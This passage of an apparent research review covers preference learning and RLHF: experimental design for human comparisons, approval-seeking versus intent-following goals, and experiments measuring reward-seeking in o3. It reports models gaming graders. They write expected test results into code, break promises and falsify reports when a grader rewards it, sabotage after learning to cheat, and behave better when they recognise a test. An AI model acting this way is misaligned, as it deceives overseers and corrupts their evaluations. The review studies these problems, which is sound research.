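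The paper proves upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. With enough comparisons, DPO's loss is at most a constant times this expression. No other method using the same comparisons can bring the loss, averaged over a range of possible values of θ*, below a smaller constant times the expression. So once someone has chosen the comparisons, a better training method can reduce the loss by at most a constant factor.

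The criterion changes the allocation in the two-feature example. Suppose the variance of the best policy's answers is 9 in the direction of (1, 1) and 1 in the direction of (1, −1). If a share s of the comparisons has difference (1, 1), the trace is 9/(2s) + 1/(2(1 − s)).

| Share of comparisons with difference (1, 1) | Trace |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 99% | 54.5 |
| 100% | 4.5 |

The best split is 75:25, and 99:1 is still very bad. But the last row has the lowest trace, even though that design gives no information about the direction (1, −1). The pseudo-inverse is zero in that direction, so the trace leaves out the error in the one direction where it could be any size.

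The guarantee therefore depends on a coverage assumption. Han and colleagues require the design to provide a minimum amount of information in every identifiable direction. A direction is identifiable if two available answers to the same request differ in it. The last row violates this requirement, so the theorem does not apply to it. In their language-model experiments, they add a small constant to the matrix before inverting it, so a missing direction adds a very large penalty. They assume that the parameters are already correct in directions where no available pair differs.

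Han and colleagues make two further simplifications that matter in practice. First, they substitute the parameters of the reference policy for θ*, which the developer does not know. They prove that the resulting design is worse than the best one by at most a constant factor, but this factor depends on how far apart the two policies are. Second, their criterion leaves out the weight p(1 − p). The proof assumes bounded scores, which keep this weight above some minimum, and absorbs it into the constants. Two designs with the same trace can therefore differ 25-fold in information if one contains evenly matched pairs and the other pairs that split 99:1.

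In simulations that satisfied all the assumptions, the design based on the reference policy did almost as well as one based on the true θ*, and both beat a uniform choice of pairs. The worst rule was to sample both answers from the reference policy, which is common practice. When the reference policy strongly favoured a few answers, this rule's results hardly improved with more labels.

Han and colleagues then trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using the IMDb dataset and measuring reward with a sentiment classifier. In one task, they generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of these pairs for training, while the baseline used the first 175 pairs. In another, they generated eight answers to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, while the baseline used the first two answers. In both tasks, models trained on the designed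 datasets earned more reward at the same distance from the reference policy, averaged over 30 repetitions of the first task and 80 of the second. The comparison is fair because each repetition drew new prompts and answers, so taking the first ones amounts to choosing at random.

The experiment on HH-RLHF is less conclusive. Han and colleagues selected from 160,800 existing comparisons, described by 128 features from a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained that model on 50% or 60% of the comparisons and had GPT-4.1 judge its answers against the preferred answers in the dataset. The model's answers won more often when it was trained on the designed selections, at both sizes and at all three sampling temperatures. But the baseline was the first 50% or 60% of the file. If the file is ordered by topic or collection date, that is not a random sample, which may account for some of the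 advantage.

### Designs for telling which answer is better

Some developers only want to know which answer in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D- and G-optimality are wasteful for this purpose, because both consider only how uncertain each gap in reward is. A gap that could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 is very uncertain, but the winner is already clear, whereas a gap between −0.2 and 0.3 is less uncertain but leaves the winner unknown. Their method therefore collects labels on pairs whose range of plausible gaps still includes zero.

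The paper's method can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal one. In an example with d unrelated pairs, one pair has a small lead ε and the rest have a lead of 1. A G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and the paper's method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Pairs of almost equally good answers are the hardest to rank, but for a chatbot their order often matters least, since choosing the slightly worse answer makes almost no difference. Zhao and Jun count every wrong ranking as equally bad. The criterion of Han and colleagues instead measures errors by their effect on the policy, which seems the better target when the developer will use the policy itself.

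### When random selection does as well

Doubts about selecting queries by model disagreement date back to the original RLHF method of 2017, in which people compared the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, recall that this selection was found to make results worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the same idea on language models and found it no better than random selection. Their reward models all started from a single pretrained model, and they suspected that the models were too similar for their disagreements to indicate errors. Later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues with different pretraining seeds fit this explanation.

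*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive recent test. It used online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training, a judge labels some pairs of them, and training continues on the new labels. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Six AI judges took the place of people: the reward models DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5. The tasks came from the harmless and helpful parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback.

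The active strategy first selected the requests on which the model's answers varied most. From the answers to those requests, it then selected the pairs with the largest estimated gap in reward. The other strategy selected pairs at random. Oh and colleagues measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, and how training changed accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

Their results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each strategy. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them. When GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, random selection reached 54.7% and active selection 49.0%, so the actively trained model did no better than its starting point. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model, against 9 seconds for random selection.

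Gemma-2B was the exception. When Oh and colleagues trained it for harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection and stayed level with active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 points with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models. The evidence is weak, because the standard deviation for random selection with Beaver, 15.9 points, is about what would result if one of the three runs had lost 28 points and the others almost nothing. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern with DeBERTa on harmlessness, but on UltraFeedback with the same judge, active selection had the large average loss.

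The study is good evidence against this strategy, but not against optimal design. If the estimated gaps are right, a pair with a gap of five points has a weight of 0.0066, about 38 times less than an evenly matched pair. A larger gap usually comes with a larger difference in features, which partly compensates, but beyond 2.4 points the drop in weight has the greater effect, as the earlier table shows. The rationale for the strategy is that a label that contradicts a confident estimate corrects a big mistake, but once the estimates are reasonable, most labels will only confirm them. Shen and colleagues included a rule of this kind among the eight they compared, and the D-optimal rules beat it.

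Oh and colleagues suggest another reason random selection did well, one that would also apply to comparisons with better strategies. When a capable model generates the answers, the pairs may already vary in most of the directions that matter, so a random sample of them is nearly as informative as a designed one. In the two-feature example, moving from a 60:40 split to 50:50 reduces the sum of the variances by only 4%. Design is worthwhile when the pool is unbalanced, as it was in the simulations of Han and colleagues.

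Cercola and colleagues report gains from active selection in language-model training. They estimate uncertainty from the last layer alone, and mix pairs that the model is unsure about with pairs of strong answers. Their language model had only 70 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. There is still no test of D-optimality or the trace criterion against truly random selection with a large model and human labels.

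### When the model writes the questions

In online training, the policy determines which answers people compare. This can help if the policy improves. Suppose answer A is the best reply to some request, and the model gives it with probability a. The probability that a random pair compares A with another answer is 2a(1 − a).

| How often the model gives A | Share of pairs that compare A with another answer |
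|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.02% |

At the start, few labels bear on A. As soon as training has made A more common, half of them do.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that formalises the upper half of this table. They study DPO in rounds, where each round collects comparisons between the current policy's own answers. If the batches are large enough, every update moves the policy into a region around the best policy where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a limit set by the batch size.

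A method that uses only the reference policy's answers needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to get within a distance ε of the right parameters. Here C measures how badly those answers cover the best policy. The method that works in rounds needs on the order of C log(R/ε) or R²/ε² comparisons, whichever is larger, where R limits how far away the best policy can be. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the method in rounds needs about 4,000 comparisons instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and the number of features.

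The condition on batch size is essential. If the model gives A 1% of the time, a first batch of 30 random pairs has a 55% chance of containing no comparison between A and another answer. Training on such a batch could make A rarer, and the second batch would then be even less likely to include one. The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a policy whose scores are linear in known features.

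The lower half of the table shows the opposite danger, that comparisons with other answers disappear as the policy settles on A. This is partly harmless, because the exact scores of answers the policy rarely gives matter little. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy also preserves some variation, but only if the reference stays the same.

Kim and colleagues show that if developers instead measure the penalty from the previous round's policy, repeated rounds raise expected reward but move the policy away from the one that the RLHF objective defines as best. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the best policy gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds by the same factors again, so after five rounds the policy gives A 99.3% of the time, and only one random pair in 1.7 million compares B with C. Developers can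 prevent this by keeping the original reference policy throughout, or by subtracting the reward that earlier rounds have already built into the policy.

A more dramatic version of the problem occurs in adaptive control, where a controller keeps re-estimating the system while running it. Suppose the system's next state is ax + bu, where x is the current state, u is the input, and the controller estimates a and b. A good controller brings the state to zero, and then the input is zero as well. Every new measurement then gives 0 = a·0 + b·0, which holds for any a and b. Small disturbances shift the estimates, and the data don't correct them. Because the controller relies on these estimates, it eventually applies a setting that makes the real system unstable, and the state suddenly grows. *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) analyses this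 behaviour. The burst produces large, varied signals, from which the controller learns a and b again. The system then settles, and the cycle can repeat.

In one run that Oh and colleagues describe, which trained Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, the model's answers lost their variation and never regained it. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to none. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled answers were empty, while the judge's win rate rose above 70%. Two empty answers have a feature difference of zero, so comparing them yields no information, and no burst follows to supply it. The variation disappeared because training optimised a flawed score, but further comparisons between the model's own answers could not have restored it.

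Engineers guard against bursting by adding a small test signal to the input, or by freezing the estimates while the data carry no information. Kim and colleagues propose something like the test signal. They take half of the comparisons in each round from the current policy and half from a fixed G-optimal design that the developer computes before training. They prove that two rounds are then enough and that the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the reference policy covers the best one. The proof requires the developer to compute a design over all possible answers to every request, which is infeasible for free text. A rougher but practical version takes a fixed share of each batch from other models, older versions, or prompts that ask for diverse answers.

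### What no design can repair

A design can only distribute labels among the possible queries, so it cannot fill gaps such as the missing religious answers to a grieving user. Generating more answers helps only if the new ones differ in ways the existing ones don't. The restriction is tighter for agents. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that a learner can request comparisons only between runs it has already produced by exploring, so the paper's method collects a batch of runs and applies optimal design to those.

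Design does not correct false labels either. If labellers mistake length for accuracy, moving from the 99:1 mixture to the equal split gives a more precise estimate of the wrong weights. Design can also increase the risk from false labels, because it concentrates comparisons on a few kinds of questions and favours evenly matched pairs, where people's choices depend most on wording and mood.

The formulas also assume that the model class is right. In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) considered engineers who fit a simple curve to a process that follows a more complicated one, so that their predictions contain errors from both noise and the wrong shape. They found that when these errors are of similar size, the best design is almost the same as if the engineers had ignored noise and guarded only against the wrong shape.

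For example, suppose the truth is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and an engineer fits a straight line. The D-optimal design takes half the measurements at −1 and half at 1, as far apart as possible. Both points give y = 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1 and is off by 1 at x = 0. Measuring at −0.58 and 0.58 instead gives a flat line at one third. This cuts the average squared error from the wrong shape to one sixth, but raises the average variance due to noise by 50%. With either design, the line passes exactly through the average measurement at each point.

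The same can happen with feedback. Suppose people like medium-length answers best and dislike very short and very long ones equally, but the reward model's score can only rise or fall steadily with length. The design computed for this model compares the shortest answers with the longest, because those pairs differ most in length. People split 50:50 on these comparisons, which gives them the greatest possible weight, and the estimated effect of length converges to zero. A few comparisons with medium-length answers would expose the mistake, but the design leaves them out.

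## Different goals that predict the same feedback

The parabola y = x² and a flat line at 1 agree at −1 and at 1, so an engineer who measures only at those points cannot tell them apart. Two models with different goals can agree in the same way on every comparison in a dataset. The intent-follower does what people intend, while the approval-seeker does whatever the labeller will approve. ("Goal" is shorthand here for a pattern in how a model behaves across many situations. It implies nothing about feelings.)

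### The argument from the labeller's mistakes

A short argument suggests that feedback tends to produce the approval-seeker:

1. The two models give different answers only where the labeller would approve of something other than what people intend.
2. Feedback records the labeller's verdict and nothing else.
3. Wherever the two models differ, therefore, feedback favours the approval-seeker.

The claim about where the two models differ is nearly right, but it leaves out ties, where the labeller likes two answers equally and the approval-seeker may give the worse one. Labels on such pairs split evenly, so they count against neither model. The claim also assumes that the approval-seeker can predict the labeller. If it flatters someone who dislikes flattery, it loses a comparison that the intent-follower would have won. People's mistakes are often harder to predict than the right answer to a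 sum, so a weak model may get more approval by aiming for the right answer, though this advantage shrinks as models get better at predicting people.

Labelling mistakes distinguish the two reward models only if they follow a pattern. If a labeller slips at random, the better answer is still the best guess about which one they will pick, so the two models agree. But suppose that labellers pick the better answer 90% of the time, except in the 2% of comparisons that contain a polished falsehood, where they pick the worse answer 90% of the time. In those cases, a reward model that scores true quality gives a probability of only 10% to the choice that labellers make 90% of the time. A thousand comparisons include about 20 such cases, and on average those 20 labels favour a reward model that copies the labellers by more than 10¹⁵ to one. More data of the same kind would increase this ratio. Without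 systematic mistakes, the labels would fit both reward models equally well, so the intent-follower can at best match a competent approval-seeker.

A comparison records only the labeller's verdict, and an automatic test used in place of a labeller records only whether the answer passed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. Many models learned to exploit the loopholes during reinforcement learning without being told to. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code. The argument that feedback records only a verdict leaves out the other material language models learn from, including demonstrations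 and ordinary text.

The conclusion is about which goal fits the labels better, but training may not find the best fit. A model can also match the labellers' verdicts through habits such as sounding confident, without predicting anyone's approval. A model with such habits would keep them if the labeller changed, whereas a model that seeks approval would adapt.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration that training can produce an unintended goal. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when they moved the coin, it often ran past it. Both goals had earned the same reward during training. Training on levels with the coin elsewhere would distinguish them, because only an agent that sought the coin would be rewarded. No comparable training example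 would distinguish a model that seeks the labeller's approval from one that pursues the intended goal, because the approval-seeking model aims for whatever the labeller rewards.

### The honest reporter and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) gives the best-known version of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. To forecast well, it may have to represent things that the cameras miss, such as a thief putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

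The developers want to access that knowledge, so they train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the training answers after watching the video. Two different reporters fit these answers: an honest reporter, which translates what the predictor represents into words, and a simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

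| Situation | Person's answer | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a picture of it | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training questions include only the situations in the top two rows, both reporters belong to the consistent set. If they also include the situation in the bottom row, the person labels it "yes" and training penalises the honest reporter. Leaving out every question that might fool people prevents this penalty, but both reporters then fit the labels equally well.

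### What would favour the honest reporter

One reply is to have better-informed people check the labels later. For example, somebody could open the vault a week afterwards and correct the answer in the bottom row. The simulator of a person watching the video would then get that row wrong. This works only if somebody can eventually find out the truth, the checked cases include the kinds of deception that matter, and the model can't tell which cases people will check. If it can tell, it can be honest only in those cases.

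Random checks need heavy penalties to change behaviour. Suppose a misleading answer earns one point more than an honest one when nobody checks, and people check 5% of cases. Honesty pays better on average only if a discovered deception costs more than 19 points. Even then, the labels do not single out the honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter could simulate the better-informed checkers instead of the original labellers. Checking therefore narrows the gap to whatever the best checkers would miss, which may be good enough in many applications but does not settle cases that nobody can investigate. (The earlier example of the installation log is of this sort if the hidden error never comes to light.)

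Others hope that training favours simpler solutions and that honesty is the simpler one. The simulator needs a model of a person, including their blind spots, while the honest reporter only has to translate the predictor's concepts into ours. This argument requires the translation to be shorter than the model of the person. That may be true if the predictor represents the world much as people do, but the translation could be long if its concepts are very unlike ours. The predictor may also already contain a model of people, because it needs one to forecast what they do, and the simulator can reuse it with almost no added complexity. Language models learn from text about what is true and text about what people believe, so neither goal is obviously easier for them to learn.

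Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the pursuit of reward as one of a family of simple motivations that fit training as well as any goal can. But it says such motivations are far from certain to arise, partly because of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flawed grader is acceptable in that task. An aligned model can then exploit the grader while still following instructions, so it can score nearly as well as a model with one of these motivations.

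A third way to tell the reporters apart is to look inside the network. If it represents "the diamond is there" separately from "a person would think the diamond is there", researchers can check which representation determines the answer. They could look for these representations with a probe, a small model that reads a property from the network's internal activity. But a probe trained only on the top two rows of the table has the same ambiguity as the reporter, since it could pick up either representation. To find the right one, researchers need either some cases where truth and appearance differ and they know the answer, or a method that does not depend on labels.

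Interventions give stronger evidence than probes alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes results for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the network distinguishes easily exploited environments from others, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So the representation affected the model's behaviour, although this does not establish that pleasing the grader was the model's overall goal.

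Researchers can practise finding a model's goal on models whose goal they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one that exploits the biases of reward models and hides this. It replicates a model that four teams investigated in an earlier auditing game. Success on such a model is encouraging, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

The model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculated at length about what each test was really for and what its developers wanted it to think they wanted. This reasoning was consistent with nearly any interpretation of the model's motives.

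### Asking where the rivals disagree

Statisticians have a method for choosing between two candidate models when ordinary data fit both. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov proposed designs that put the measurements where the rivals' predictions differ most. They treat one model, f₁, as true and let the parameters θ of the rival, f₂, adjust to fit it as well as they can. The best design maximises the disagreement that remains:

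min over θ of the average of (f₁(x) − f₂(x, θ))²

The average is taken over the measurement points. In the example with the parabola and the straight line, the D-optimal points −1 and 1 give a disagreement of zero, as do −0.58 and 0.58. The best design takes a quarter of the measurements at −1, half at 0 and a quarter at 1. The best-fitting line is then flat at ½ and misses the parabola by ½ at every measurement point, so the disagreement is ¼.

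When the rival is an approval-seeker, a test has to let it adjust to what it expects the grader to want. A tester might ask a question that most labellers get wrong, expecting the approval-seeker to repeat their mistake. But the approval-seeker may guess that this tester knows better and answer correctly. Any behaviour is consistent with approval-seeking under some expectation about what the grader wants, so the experimenter has to control that expectation to separate the two goals.

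### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research ran an experiment of this kind. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs, so reward-seeking is approval-seeking directed at graders in general.

They changed these beliefs by training on invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and company memos, written as though some claim were true. Each set described what a grader, users or managers prefer, but not how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply copy behaviour described in the documents. A capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or suspect a test, although prompting would have been easier.

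The researchers began with matters of style that have no right answer, such as whether Python code should use single or double quotation marks. They trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards single quotes while users prefer double quotes, and the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

share of single quotes in the first copy − share of single quotes in the second copy

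If the first copy uses single quotes in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the copies follow users instead, and zero if they choose quotes out of fixed habit. The conflict between the two parties' preferences matters because earlier trials that taught only one party's preference failed. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must respect the law, and adopted the style.

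To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct target for all three. For example, with the grader set against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points on one feature. But on three other types of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader, and partly to weak training of that version.

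They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late version, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

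Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

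The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers prefer log-odds for comparing gaps on style because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. In log-odds, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The late version's 9% matters as much as its 87%, because someone who had seen only the copy that expected rewards for honesty would have considered the late version the more honest model. Safety training could have the same effect as these documents if it mainly teaches a model that graders reward honesty. The model would then behave more honestly, but only as long as it expected graders to reward it for doing so.

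Models that cheat on their tasks also respond more strongly to beliefs about graders. Redwood Research had trained two models to exploit flaws in their tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one large training run, at least on coding tasks. The comparison between copies rules out fixed habits. The researchers examined other explanations, such as the late version absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate. They cannot rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents about graders and those about the other parties. The result does not seem to hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried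 to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The versions of o3 tested also differ from the released product, which had safety training.

### Does more varied training help?

In the regression at the start, one new kind of input settled what a million similar measurements could not, but more varied training may not select the intended goal in the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

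*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, taken from evolutionary biology, to split the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. If 10% of answers mention the grader and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely, selection raises the share to 12%. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself, as when the same answer triggers different internal activity after the update. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, the equation accurately tracked changes in several internal features. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but not with its exact course.

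The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict how common a behaviour will become from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward. The advantage shifts the behaviour's log-odds. The single learning constant was fitted on one run, and predicted gains in reward correlated with actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs.

A simplified calculation shows why varied training environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose that each environment has its own shortcut, like running to the right, and that seeking reward works equally well everywhere. Before training, the model uses the shortcut 99.3% of the time and seeks reward 0.7% of the time, which puts reward-seeking five units behind in log-odds. The full training run can add ten units in total to a strategy that is reinforced in every environment, as reward-seeking is, but each shortcut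 is reinforced only in its own environment.

| Number of environments | Gain of each shortcut | Gain of reward-seeking | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 98% |

The calculation assumes that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others. If it does not, the advantage shrinks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

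Doing what people intend also works across environments, so variety should help it against the shortcuts as much as it helps reward-seeking. Variety therefore removes goals like running to the right but does not favour either doing what people intend or doing what the grader rewards. Those two earn different rewards only where the grader makes systematic mistakes, and there reward-seeking earns more. Højmark and colleagues warn that widening the training data may not remove reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an aligned model. More varied data would help if the extra cases also had better labels, such as those from the later checks described above.

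Varied training data can still improve behaviour well beyond the training tasks. OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, and the model improved on dozens of independent evaluations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models which learned to cheat in Anthropic's real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Varied safety training with human feedback was one of three remedies that worked, along with preventing the cheating and inoculation prompting. It is unclear how much of that improvement would remain if the model expected graders to reward something else, and ordinary evaluations cannot settle this because they are graded too.

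Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction still needs a direct test on large models. The o3 experiment was not a direct test because it compared earlier and later stages of one run, rather than runs that differed in the variety of their environments. A suitable test would hold computation fixed, vary the number of environments, and measure the grader gap after each run.

### When a model recognises a test

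A model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20% of all other cases. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind will give the same result.

A model can be aware of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's own tests of the model. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Awareness alone does not mean that the model behaved differently. OpenAI likewise distinguishes between a model reasoning about oversight and a model behaving better because it recognises a test.

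Experiments on reward-seeking have the same weakness when the conflict appears in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 study, reports that a late version of the model answered 4 when a request for a random odd number came with a stray note saying that the grader rewarded even numbers. But when Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a choice between a style that users wanted and one that a grader wanted, it treated the contrast as a test and chose the users' style, as a model that follows users' intent would have done.

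## What decides behaviour where the feedback does not

A language model has to answer every request, including those for which the comparisons don't determine the right answer. Four things then decide what it does. The first is pretraining, the long initial stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. The second is the penalty that keeps it near the reference policy. The third is the architecture and optimiser, which determine how training on one request changes the answers to others. The fourth is any explicit rules that developers add for acting under uncertainty.

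### The reference policy as the default

For each request, the best RLHF policy has the form given earlier:

π*(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the reward model gives all answers to a request the same score, the exponential factor cancels and the trained policy copies the reference policy exactly. The model then does whatever pretraining and the imitation step taught it.

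More often the reward model extrapolates, and gives an unfamiliar answer D a score that no comparison supports. Suppose D is really as good as the alternatives, which all have equal scores, but the reward model overrates it. If the reference policy gives D with probability p, the trained policy gives it with the odds

p / (1 − p) × e^(error/τ)

The effect of the error is therefore proportional to how often the reference policy gives D. The table shows how often the trained policy gives D when the reward model overrates it by five points.

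| Reference policy gives D | Trained policy, τ = 1 | Trained policy, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 94% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| Once in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| Never | Never | Never |

An answer with a starting probability p of 0.001 remains a minority at τ = 1 but makes up almost all answers at τ = 0.5. The odds grow in proportion to p but exponentially with the error, so a low starting probability protects against small errors much better than against large ones. At p = 0.001, D makes up more than half of all answers once the error exceeds 6.9τ, which is only 0.69 points if τ is 0.1.

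Underrating an answer does far less harm here than overrating it. If the reward model underrates D by five points at τ = 1, D's share falls from 0.1% to 0.0007%, and users lose at most the benefit of an answer they rarely received.

This protection has two limits. First, the reference policy may behave badly in an open region, for example when using tools, where good behaviour in chat does not reliably carry over. Second, developers calculate the penalty only on training requests, so nothing measures how far the policy moves on others. Latham and Moharrami make a similar point about their own guarantee, which covers the average over a fixed distribution of requests, but not individual requests or a different distribution.

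### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

Pessimistic methods follow an explicit rule of choosing the policy whose worst plausible result is best, instead of trusting the estimated reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give the standard analysis for human feedback in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, which includes the case where the reward is linear in known features.

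1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons, and collect all weightings close enough to the fitted one into a confidence set. The set is narrow in directions where the compared answers differed a lot and wide in the others. It contains the true weights with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
2. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weighting in the set gives it.
3. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

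With linear rewards, the second step has a formula. The lowest value is the estimated value minus a discount of

f × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ − v)‖

where f is the radius of the set, Σ is again the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, φ is the average feature list of the policy's answers and v is that of a baseline answer. In the earlier dataset where 99% of the pairs had the difference (1, 1) and 1% had (1, −1), an answer one unit away from the baseline along (1, 1) gets a discount of 0.7f. One unit along (1, −1) costs 7f.

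The baseline is needed because of the free constant for each request. Zhu and colleagues describe two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the same value for the first feature, so comparing them reveals nothing about its weight, and without a baseline both answers could get an arbitrarily large discount. Subtracting (1, 0) from both removes the problem. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature list in the data as the baseline.

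Suppose, then, that B is the baseline and the confidence set allows these leads over it.

| Answer | Estimated lead over B | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | −4 | 10 |

A policy that trusts the estimates gives D, and a pessimistic one gives A.

If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy's true value is at least its lowest value. That lowest value is at least as high as any other policy's, because the method chose the policy with the highest one. Any other policy's true value exceeds its own lowest value by at most the width of its range. The chosen policy therefore falls short of any other policy by at most the width of that other policy's range. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that the guarantee depends only on how much the learner underestimates the best policy, so the huge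 range for D weakens it only if D is the best answer.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with d features and n comparisons, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) times the distance used in the discount, calculated for the best policy. They also construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that trusts the estimates loses at least 0.1 on average however large n is, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks with 1/√n. This happens because an answer can appear in only one comparison and win it by luck, and its best-fitting score is then the highest the model class allows.

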